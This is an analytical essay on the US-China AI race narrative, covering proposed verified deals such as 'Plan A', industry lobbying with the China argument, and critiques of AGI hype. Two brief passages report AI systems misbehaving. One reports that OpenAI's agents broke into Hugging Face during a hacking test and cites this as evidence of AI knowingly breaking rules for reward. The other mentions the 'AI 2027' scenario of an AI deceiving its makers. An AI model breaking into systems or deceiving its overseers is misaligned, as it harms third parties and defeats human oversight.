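Alexander argues that Beijing would accept the plan because it shares many of Washington's worries and, since it is currently losing, would benefit from an enforced tie. The same terms could make the plan unacceptable in America. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the terms that would attract China, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If a deal preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections can't resolve this disagreement, because it would be about what each country gets.

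Other critics worry about how the deal would work in practice. *ai 2040 is it actually a deal* notes that each side could destroy the other's computing power if it accepted the loss of its own, but that the plan has almost no procedure for settling disputes short of that. Evidence of a forbidden AI project might come from a divided panel of experts, which would be less clear than a missile launch detected by radar. Beijing might also worry that an unstable American president would trigger that destruction for an unrelated reason. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include, that he would welcome a better proposal, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present one.

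Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the more dangerous possibility that the deal collapses when far more computing power is available for an intelligence explosion. Under the plan, software progress pauses from about 2030 while the world keeps building data centres, so total computing power grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or about 10,000-fold overall. Kokotajlo's fourth principle is meant to prevent this by ensuring that data centres built after the deal are destroyed if it breaks down. But governments would have to destroy the most valuable equipment on earth just when they had stopped trusting each other.

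### An answer or a concession

Plan A answers Saffron Huang's objection that "AI 2027" gave most readers nothing to do. Kokotajlo has now made the recommendations he promised, in more detail than most of his critics have, and they call for the kind of agreement that the critics accused him of making harder to reach. It is no longer plausible to claim that his group wants a race.

But the timing supports the critics, because "Plan A" came out fifteen months after "AI 2027". JD Vance had already read "AI 2027" by May 2025, when it came with no proposal. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi expects that most people who encounter the new plan won't read it and will reduce it to a few sentences, chiefly that we should slow down AI and make a deal with China to do so. If he is right about how people absorb long scenarios, many people probably reduced "AI 2027" to the message that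 China is racing the US.

The plan also keeps much of the race narrative. According to Astral Codex Ten, its president turns to China because analysts insist that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage. The plan is written so that America makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests, which includes trying to thwart America. SmarterX reports that the alternatives include a Plan B, in which a US-led coalition fights China, and a Plan C, in which America uses up its lead. These closely resemble Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's strategies. Kokotajlo's group still thinks a race will happen by default, and has concluded that a deal is the best way out.

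In July 2026, Kokotajlo moved further towards the critics on one point. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress mostly follows American progress and would slow down too. In 2024, Tegmark had also proposed starting with national standards. If Kokotajlo is right about why China keeps up, the standard argument against American restraint is much weaker, because a pause in America would let China close a gap of a few months but would not simply give it the lead.

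His team puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and he thinks there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if they did. On those figures, the chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe is between about 4 and 17 per cent. He told Axios that it was good to recommend what would work, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

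### What happened to cooperation

No public case shows officials dropping an agreement they wanted because of the race narrative, which would be the clearest evidence that the narrative pushed cooperation aside. There is better evidence that race talk made cooperation harder for the people who favoured it. Opponents attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with Chinese scientists, and a participant at the Shanghai conference complained that American talk of dominance made it harder to argue for safety in China.

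The Sanders episode is evidence that contact with Chinese researchers is politically risky in Washington. Forecasts of AGI may have increased that risk, but they didn't create it. American politicians were attacking each other for being soft on China over trade, universities and the pandemic well before Congress was discussing superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. This race argument is about domestic rules, but it could also affect diplomacy, because a government that won't regulate its own companies for fear of China can't offer matching rules when it asks China to regulate Chinese ones.

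The diplomatic record since 2024 is mixed. In November 2024, five months after "Situational Awareness" came out, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the joint declaration on AI and the United States refused to. The change of president explains the US reversal better than any essay does, because the new administration disliked most international agreements and had little interest in AGI at the time.

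In 2026, people inside the industry and people who had forecast the race called for a slower pace. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, the same month as Plan A. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Two years earlier, his strategy had been for democracies to scale up quickly and isolate their adversaries. He may not have abandoned that strategy, since someone can want both a lead and an agreement. But he was now proposing cooperation before the coalition of democracies had won anything, which is the order the critics wanted.

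Donald Trump first responded in the language of the race. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", citing a New York Times report from two days after Amodei's essay. Yet on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November.

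These talks count against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that the race narrative made talking impossible. The administration agreed to regular discussions with China even after titling its AI plan "Winning the Race". The talks don't refute the weaker claim that the narrative delayed cooperation or kept it shallow. A dialogue and an incident channel don't limit training runs or provide for inspections of data centres, just as the Cold War hotline didn't stop governments from building missiles.

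### Whether alarm brought the two sides together

The critics and the forecasters disagree about what governments do when they start to believe in superintelligence. Situational Awareness states the pessimistic view most clearly. Aschenbrenner argues that if both governments take AGI seriously enough to fear it, both also realise that falling months behind could be permanent. On this view, believing in superintelligence gives governments a reason to want a treaty but also makes any treaty unstable.

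Kokotajlo draws the opposite lesson from the Second World War. The Soviet Union had cooperated with Nazi Germany and attacked Poland and Finland, yet it and the United States became allies within months of gaining a common enemy. Their staffs stayed in constant contact while Soviet spies stole atomic bomb secrets. He thinks fear of uncontrollable AI could bring the United States and China together in the same way, because AI, unlike a nuclear arsenal, might turn on its owner. The alliance is a good example of cooperation without trust, but Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so neither country needed a forecast to believe in the threat.

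If a verified deal requires both governments to fear superintelligence, the texts that spread this fear may have helped make one possible. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a politician who doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to make a deal with China about it. This is a problem for critics who want both less alarm and a treaty. They could reasonably answer that governments have agreed to test products, report accidents and keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions without believing in superintelligence. Such agreements would be useful, though they wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

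Washington's name for the September talks suggests that alarm had some influence. "Superintelligence" was a specialist's word when Aschenbrenner wrote, and two years later it was the title of a diplomatic channel. Beijing's statement, issued a day later, called the channel the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which suggests the two sides did not yet agree on what they were meeting to discuss. Within two months, however, Qiushi had published its warning about an intelligence explosion.

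Events in 2026 probably did more than the essays to produce this alarm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking abilities. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. An agreement on handling AI incidents would be a natural response to a serious one, whether or not anyone involved had read a scenario. Still, people understand such events through the ideas they already have. Someone who had read "AI 2027" would have recognised a machine that deceives its makers, though another reader might have thought first of what a Chinese agent could do.

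## Who gained from the race narrative

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the US government its proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the document mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules on training data. AI companies do use the race narrative. It is harder to tell whether they gained from it, because that depends on what governments would have done anyway. Even if a company did gain, it may not have learned the narrative from Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo.

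Critics often treat three claims as a single charge. There is excellent evidence that companies used the race narrative, mixed evidence that they gained from it, and very little evidence that they got it from the short-timeline forecasts.

### Tracing the China argument

The most detailed account of how companies used the narrative is "When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 preprint by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They trace how the technology industry has invoked a race with China to promote policies including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Lu's article in Transformer draws heavily on the preprint, so the two count as one piece of research. The article compares what executives, investors and officials said in adverts, white papers and hearings with what they wanted from government at the time.

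In Lu's telling, American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China published its national AI plan. Consumer technology companies soon used that fear to resist regulation, and defence companies used it to sell AI to the Pentagon. Officials under Biden used the same fear to justify keeping advanced chips out of China, and officials under Trump used it to justify selling China some of them. Officials who disagree about AGI could honestly reach opposite policies, but this reversal suggests that some people chose a policy first and cited China to justify it afterwards.

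Tracing of this kind can show who used the argument, when, and for what, but not how much it helped them. Measuring that would require comparing campaigns that mentioned China with similar ones that didn't, to see which succeeded more often. Samm Sacks told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. That may be so, but at least one campaign that relied on the China argument lost badly.

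Lu also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the Tarbell Center, where Lu is a resident journalist. The article lists the foundation among those that seem to have shaped Biden's China policy. It funded the research centres CSET and RAND, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation's money supported an attack on ideas that its other grantees had helped to spread, which is evidence against the view that money dictates what people write.

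### What the companies asked for and what they got

Most of the cases below come from Transformer. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* collects the statements about state AI laws.

| Campaign | How China came into it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's pitch to US intelligence officials, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", so OpenAI needed billions in public money | No sign that OpenAI got the money |
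| Opposition to California's SB 1047, 2024 | Compulsory safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI" | The legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it |
| OpenAI's proposals for the Action Plan, 2025 | Beating China was a reason for every request | The plan promised faster permits and more government purchasing, but left copyright alone |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | A trade group called it "important in the race against China" | The House passed it and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
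| Leading the Future, a political fund, from August 2025 | It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" | It raised more than $100 million |

Altman's claim, which one official came to see as a sales pitch, stands out because it was specific and nobody has since produced evidence for it. OpenAI was then a small non-profit, and it eventually got its funding from Microsoft.

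SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to lobby their assembly members against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted, objecting in his veto message that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The message didn't mention China, so it is hard to attribute the veto to the warning about China.

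The ban on state AI laws was a better test, because its supporters relied so heavily on competition with China to argue for it. A lobbyist warned that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America down, and supporters ran adverts saying that China must not get the upper hand. The Senate voted almost unanimously against the ban. Trump pursued part of the same aim by executive order that December, so the companies did get something, but he already wanted to deregulate.

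Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Meta has set up two super PACs of its own. Anthropic, by contrast, has given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Capelouto (2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos portraying China as a technological threat. Some supporters of the industry have also blamed Chinese propaganda for local opposition to data centres, a claim experts told Capelouto was far-fetched.

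The clearest gains are in defence. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI were urging it to spend more because of China. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Still, the Pentagon has its own reasons to worry about the Chinese army, and it might have bought much the same software without Wang's testimony.

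Jacob Helberg, one of the twelve commissioners behind the 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project, was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. This connection is relevant because the proposal called for long government contracts with AI companies.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, gives the clearest picture of the argument passing from companies to politicians. It found that industry witnesses often appealed to competition and hostility between countries and linked unrestricted AI development with American values. A number of senators then made the same link, though they may have believed it before the hearings.

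Tech executives have cited China inconsistently when arguing against regulation, sometimes because it has less regulation and sometimes because it has too much. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors with different rules. At a later hearing, the head of the AI company DeepMedia warned senators against adopting China's regulations. DeepMedia's account of China is closer to the facts, at least for chatbots. Lawfare reports that by the end of 2025 more than 700 generative AI models had completed the filing that Beijing requires.

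### Opposite policies from one narrative

Anthropic and Nvidia both say that America must stay ahead of China, but they want opposite policies on chip exports. Dario Amodei has called for tighter export controls and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each position suits the company's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia would like to sell them chips.

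The industry as a whole can't be the beneficiary of chip policy, because any decision Washington makes will cost some company money. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock when the government required licences for the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology leaders had by then reached the limit of what they could earn behind such controls and were looking abroad. Nvidia later won permission to export its better H200 chip, but Lawfare reports that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, to steer their orders to Chinese chip makers.

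Nvidia gains more when many countries feel they must compete in AI than from a race between the US and China, because it loses sales when Washington forbids a country to buy its chips. It promotes what it calls sovereign AI, in which each country builds its own systems with its own data and infrastructure, and mostly with Nvidia's chips. The European Commission, for example, has announced a €20 billion programme to build centres with 100,000 processors each.

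An event that strengthens the race narrative can still lose investors money. In January 2025, American politicians treated DeepSeek's R1 model as a new Sputnik, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors thought efficient models would need fewer chips. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how the US government, Chinese state media and users of the forums Reddit and Zhihu talked about DeepSeek. American officials saw DeepSeek's Nvidia chips as a leak in the export controls, while Chinese state media saw them as proof that the controls had failed. Engineers on Zhihu complained that Chinese AI still depended on Nvidia's software, and Reddit users discussed the share price.

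Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. For example, the US government limited which chips Nvidia could sell to China, a Chinese laboratory did well with the less capable version, and a House committee treated that success as a reason for more controls. The cycle can continue without anyone lying or any single company profiting at every step.

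When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he also asked for tighter chip controls and action against Chinese companies that train their models on American ones. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Amodei's other requests make that suspicion reasonable. But if executives who want to speed up and those who want to slow down are both protecting their profits, the profit motive doesn't show which of them is right.

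### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner has the most direct financial interest of any of the authors except Amodei. Soon after publishing his essay, he started a hedge fund called Situational Awareness LP, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. In spring 2026, Transformer put its assets at more than $1.5 billion, but newspapers had already reported that figure in summer 2025, so it is probably out of date. Most of the money presumably belongs to the fund's clients, but a fund that charged a typical 2 per cent a year would collect $30 million annually on $1.5 billion, before taking any share of the profits.

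The essay called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electricity, and the fund owns shares in the companies that would build it. This conflict of interest gives Aschenbrenner a reason to keep forecasting rapid growth and would make a public change of mind costly. But it is poor evidence that he didn't believe what he wrote, because someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 would probably have bought similar shares.

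Aschenbrenner's fund depends much less on the race with China than on the forecast of rapid progress. It makes money if somebody spends heavily on AI, and so far most of that spending has come from private companies competing with one another. A race between states might even hurt the fund. Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of AGI, and if it does, it may leave shareholders little of the profit. Critics who want to tie the fund to his essay would have a stronger case if they focused on his timelines rather than his chapter about China.

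Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence in its approach to safety. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take them. His departure makes it very hard to argue that he wrote "AI 2027" to enrich AI companies, though it doesn't prove that his forecasts are right.

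### Where the lobbyists got their argument

Much of the lobbying predates all the disputed texts. In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, was already complaining that industry and national security figures used the race to fend off antitrust and privacy rules. In June 2023, a year before Aschenbrenner published, Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz wrote an essay calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

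He could still have influenced what lobbyists said later. If so, their arguments after mid-2024 should contain the ideas that set his essay apart, such as superintelligence, an intelligence explosion, or a short lead that becomes permanent. These ideas hardly appear in the lobbyists' published slogans. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a warning in OpenAI's 2025 proposals about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". That date matches the Chinese government's 2017 plan, where any lobbyist could have found it. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, says that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Zuckerberg was still recommending "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", much as he had in 2018.

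A company that wants lighter regulation has good reason not to cite the short-timeline texts. "AI 2027" depicts a company very like OpenAI whose AI lies to its makers and, in one ending, kills everyone, which would weaken the case for fewer rules. White House officials who rejected forecasts of near-term AGI, such as Sriram Krishnan, found the race narrative just as useful.

Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, has also disputed the industry's favourite argument about the race, that safety rules would make the United States lose it. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he accepts that there is a race but points out that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and that its advantage is growing.

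The companies may have learned much of their language from the government. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing by He and Heeks, found that the "cold war" framing comes largely from state actors and policy pundits, who see AI as central to national security and ideological rivalry. Axios reported that Biden's senior officials were blunter about beating China in private than in public, whereas people who merely want to sell a policy usually save their strongest language for the public. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Washington's strategy reflects genuine concerns, though he thinks the idea of a decisive race to AGI needs closer examination.

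The texts may have mattered more to investors than to lobbyists. A lobbyist can simply argue that China is catching up, but someone raising billions for a data centre has to explain where the returns will come from, and AGI by 2027 is a powerful explanation. Aschenbrenner's fund is the best evidence that the essay helped to raise money. Nobody has measured how much of the industry's other investment resulted from the essay, and companies were already spending enormous sums before it came out.

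### Public money and weaker rules

AI ethics critics have a broader complaint that doesn't depend on whether lobbyists were sincere. In 2025, the AI Now Institute argued that companies had used an older arms-race argument mainly to resist regulation. In what it calls the "AI arms race 2.0", governments also support the leading companies with investment, subsidies and export controls, on the theory that whatever helps those companies helps the nation. AI Now thinks this could make the companies too strategically important for any government to let them fail.

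AI Now traces the newer version of the race narrative to Biden, whose officials wanted to clear the way for data centres, with a few conditions such as renewable energy use and security standards. Trump kept the support but dropped conditions. Meanwhile, AI companies moved closer to the armed forces. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta offered its models to the government for national security that November, and Google ended its own ban on AI weapons in February 2025. AI Now argues that people who ask for accountability now seem to be harming the country as well as innovation.

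This account explains well why companies like the race narrative, but it is less convincing about why American regulation fails. AI Now mentions a data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill that all faced the arms-race argument in Congress. None became law, but American privacy and antitrust bills often fail even when nobody brings up China.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri narrows the question in "Mutually Assured Deregulation". He leaves aside whether the race is real and asks whether giving up safety rules would help a country win it. He calls that bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says that it makes three false promises:

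- **A lasting lead.** The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, so a country would give up its safeguards permanently for an advantage that lasts months.
- **Faster innovation.** Clear rules can attract investment and reduce uncertainty about liability. Abiri says environmental standards didn't kill the car industry but created Tesla and BYD.
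- **More security.** Without rules, hostile states get better tools for propaganda, more people get help with biological weapons, and companies rush to deploy AGI that nobody can control.

The security argument is the most persuasive because it shows how deregulation could defeat the hawks' own goal. The car makers are a weaker example, since Tesla and BYD also received a great deal of government money. The figures on the performance gap need some care too, because a small difference in test scores can hide a large difference in what systems can do. The gap also doesn't seem to have closed further. The Global Times report puts it at 2.7 per cent, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Aschenbrenner would add that a lead of a few months would be decisive during an intelligence explosion, even though it matters little in normal times.

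Abiri treats losing control of AGI as the gravest long-term danger, and he cites the warning in "AI 2027" that governments have less time for diplomacy as a race speeds up. He is therefore closer to Kokotajlo than to the critics who regard the scenario as industry publicity, although all of them think the race narrative serves powerful companies.

### AGI as "deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and treats AGI itself as the product that companies are selling. Ordinary hype is short-lived because people soon find out whether the new gadget works. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise and investors can go on believing it. A company that promises general intelligence can also redefine its goal after a disappointment, which is harder for a company that promises a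 new kind of insulin.

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital makes this worse because its investors look for products that don't exist yet and might return many times their money. They need stories about the future, and those stories attract funds that help build what they describe. The paper is theoretical. It analyses statements by leading promoters of AGI but doesn't measure how those statements affected investment.

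The theory of deep hype fits some talk of AGI well but the short-timeline texts badly. According to the theory, deep hype avoids predictions that can be checked and found wrong. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both gave specific years. Kokotajlo's group also predicted test scores, then graded its own forecasts and reported a shortfall. The theory would start to fit if 2027 and 2028 passed without AGI and the forecasters kept postponing the date while investors kept putting in money.

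### Why opposing the race doesn't satisfy these critics

Safety researchers such as Max Tegmark also oppose the race, but ethics critics often don't welcome them as allies. When Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied that the request itself fed the hype. They said it encouraged people to worry about imaginary digital minds and overlook what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

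These critics argue that a warning that AI may take over the world also advertises how powerful AI is. In their view, it convinces investors that the potential rewards are enormous and convinces governments to listen to the few people who understand the technology, many of whom work for the companies that sell it. The history gives this argument some support. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they were worried about its rapid progress, then founded another company that builds the same kind of system.

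Belsunces Gonçalves describes longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a central moral concern, as part of "cyberlibertarianism", which treats democratic regulation as an obstacle. On this account, investors who claim to protect humanity's future can present a gamble as a moral duty. Politicians can also use safety researchers' vocabulary while rejecting their advice. Homeland Security News Wire quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

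This grouping is flawed because it puts bitter opponents on the same side. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction, co-sponsored SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill by warning about China. Kokotajlo's "Plan A" would put government inspectors in every data centre, a policy very far from free-market fundamentalism.

The grouping is more convincing as a complaint about whose concerns get attention. Tegmark and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything in AI policy, but both debate what to do about extremely powerful AI, and neither starts from the person who lost a benefit claim because of a faulty algorithm. A safety researcher can win the argument against racing without helping that person.

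### Whether talk of superintelligence crowds out present harms

Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this complaint in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Every group was more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

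This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both things, but it doesn't show what happens to scarcer resources, such as legislators' time or foundations' budgets. A fair test of the critics' claim would track staff, hearings and grants over several years to see whether work on present harms shrank as interest in AGI grew. The race narrative may also crowd out attention to present harms even if extinction warnings don't, since it implies that rules of every kind are dispensable.

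By 2026, AGI was also harder to dismiss as pure fiction. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents have become so important in AI engineering that the feedback loop behind the forecasts has arguably begun. They also cite a 2026 Nature article arguing that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. Belsunces Gonçalves's doubts about whether AGI is technically feasible look weaker than they did in 2025.

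Gebru's complaint that nobody can define AGI has held up better. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined forecast gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Three years later, researchers looking at the same systems disagreed about whether human-level AI had already arrived or was still decades away. We would expect roughly this kind of disagreement if the term has no settled meaning. In that case, both the US and China could claim to have won a race to AGI.

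AI can do serious damage without meeting anyone's definition of general intelligence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, whether or not they count as general intelligence. An ethics critic can fairly describe the break-in as a present harm, in which a company failed to control its product and somebody else suffered. Tegmark would see it as an early example of losing control. Both would want outsiders to inspect such systems and the law to hold their makers responsible.

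The race narrative hinders both a moratorium on AI development and government regulation of AI. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to Reuters as relayed by Global Times. He added that AI companies could regulate themselves.
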